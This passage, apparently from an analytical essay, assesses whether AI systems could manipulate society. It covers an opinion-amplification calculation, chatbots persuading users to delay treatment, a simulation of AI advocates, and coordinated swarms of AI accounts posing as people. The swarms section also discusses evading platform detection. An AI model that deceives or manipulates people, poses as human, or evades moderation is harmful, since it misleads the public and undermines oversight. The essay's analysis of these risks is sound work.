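Suppose everyone starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the AI moves each post 5% of the way towards 100, so that a post expressing 50 reads as 52.5. If people give their original opinion a weight of 10% and what they read a weight of 90%, the average rises to 52.3 after one round and 54.2 after two, because people now write more favourable posts and the AI shifts them again. The average settles at about 65.5, a change about six times as large as the AI's first edit. If people give the two equal weight, the average settles at 52.4, and the network does not amplify the edit. The amplification therefore depends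 on how stubborn people are, which varies between people and between topics.

The AI does not need to predict public opinion in this process. It edits one post at a time, and the effects spread through the network. This is the best argument that many small influences can change a society without a model of society. But the calculation assumes that the AI edits every post and that no rival pushes opinion the other way. A shift in average opinion is also not by itself a serious harm.

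A simpler way to cause large-scale harm is to manipulate many people separately, which requires no network. If a chatbot persuaded one in 100,000 of its 800 million weekly users to put off urgent treatment, 8,000 people would be in danger, though nobody has measured such a rate. Each of those people would be harmed whether or not the others were, so a system that can harm one person with a person-level model can harm thousands the same way.

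Elections, markets and movements differ because the result depends on how other people react. Gaining 40,000 votes doesn't help a candidate who still loses. Someone who spreads a false rumour about a share has to sell before other traders work out that it is false, and so has to predict what they will do. A movement needs its members to act at the same time, and its leaders have to judge how the police and the public will respond. A system that can't predict these reactions would need luck to succeed.

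In a simulation, *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) found that whether people switch sides or become neutral can depend on the topic. It placed 80 AI advocates among 200 simulated people for 50 rounds, and the advocates argued against the majority view on each topic. Opinion shifted the way the advocates wanted on all four topics. Many of the simulated people joined the opposing side on capitalism, while supporters of feminism mostly became neutral. The advocates made up more than a quarter of the population, which would be hard to arrange in a real country, and the simulated people were themselves language models. Still, an operator who needed to turn supporters into opponents, not just make them neutral, would have to know in advance which effect to expect on that topic.

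### Swarms

The most serious argument that combines these effects is about swarms, which are large numbers of AI accounts that pose as unconnected people and coordinate their messages. Yan and colleagues warn that coordinated agents could manipulate online discussion at scale because people can't tell them from humans. A swarm could surround each target with apparent agreement, as the groups of three agents did, and keep it up for months at little cost. Lee and Lee call such staged agreement "consensus theater". A swarm could also solve part of the attention problem, because people who would never click on an invitation to chat with a political bot do read replies to their own posts.

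The separate parts of this argument have some support, but the experiments don't show that they work together. Five agents were no more persuasive than three, and people resisted when they suspected coordination. The Reddit accounts persuaded people who had asked to hear arguments against their own views, but might have persuaded hardly anyone in a hostile forum.

A swarm is also easier to catch than a single chatbot in a private conversation. Although participants in Yan and colleagues' experiment couldn't recognise their AI teammates, software could identify them very accurately from their messages. Once a platform starts removing accounts, the operator has to predict what the platform looks for and replace the lost accounts with ones that behave differently. A model of people can be enough for a swarm to deceive its readers, but to survive an entire election campaign it also needs a model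 of the platform, its moderators and the journalists looking for it.
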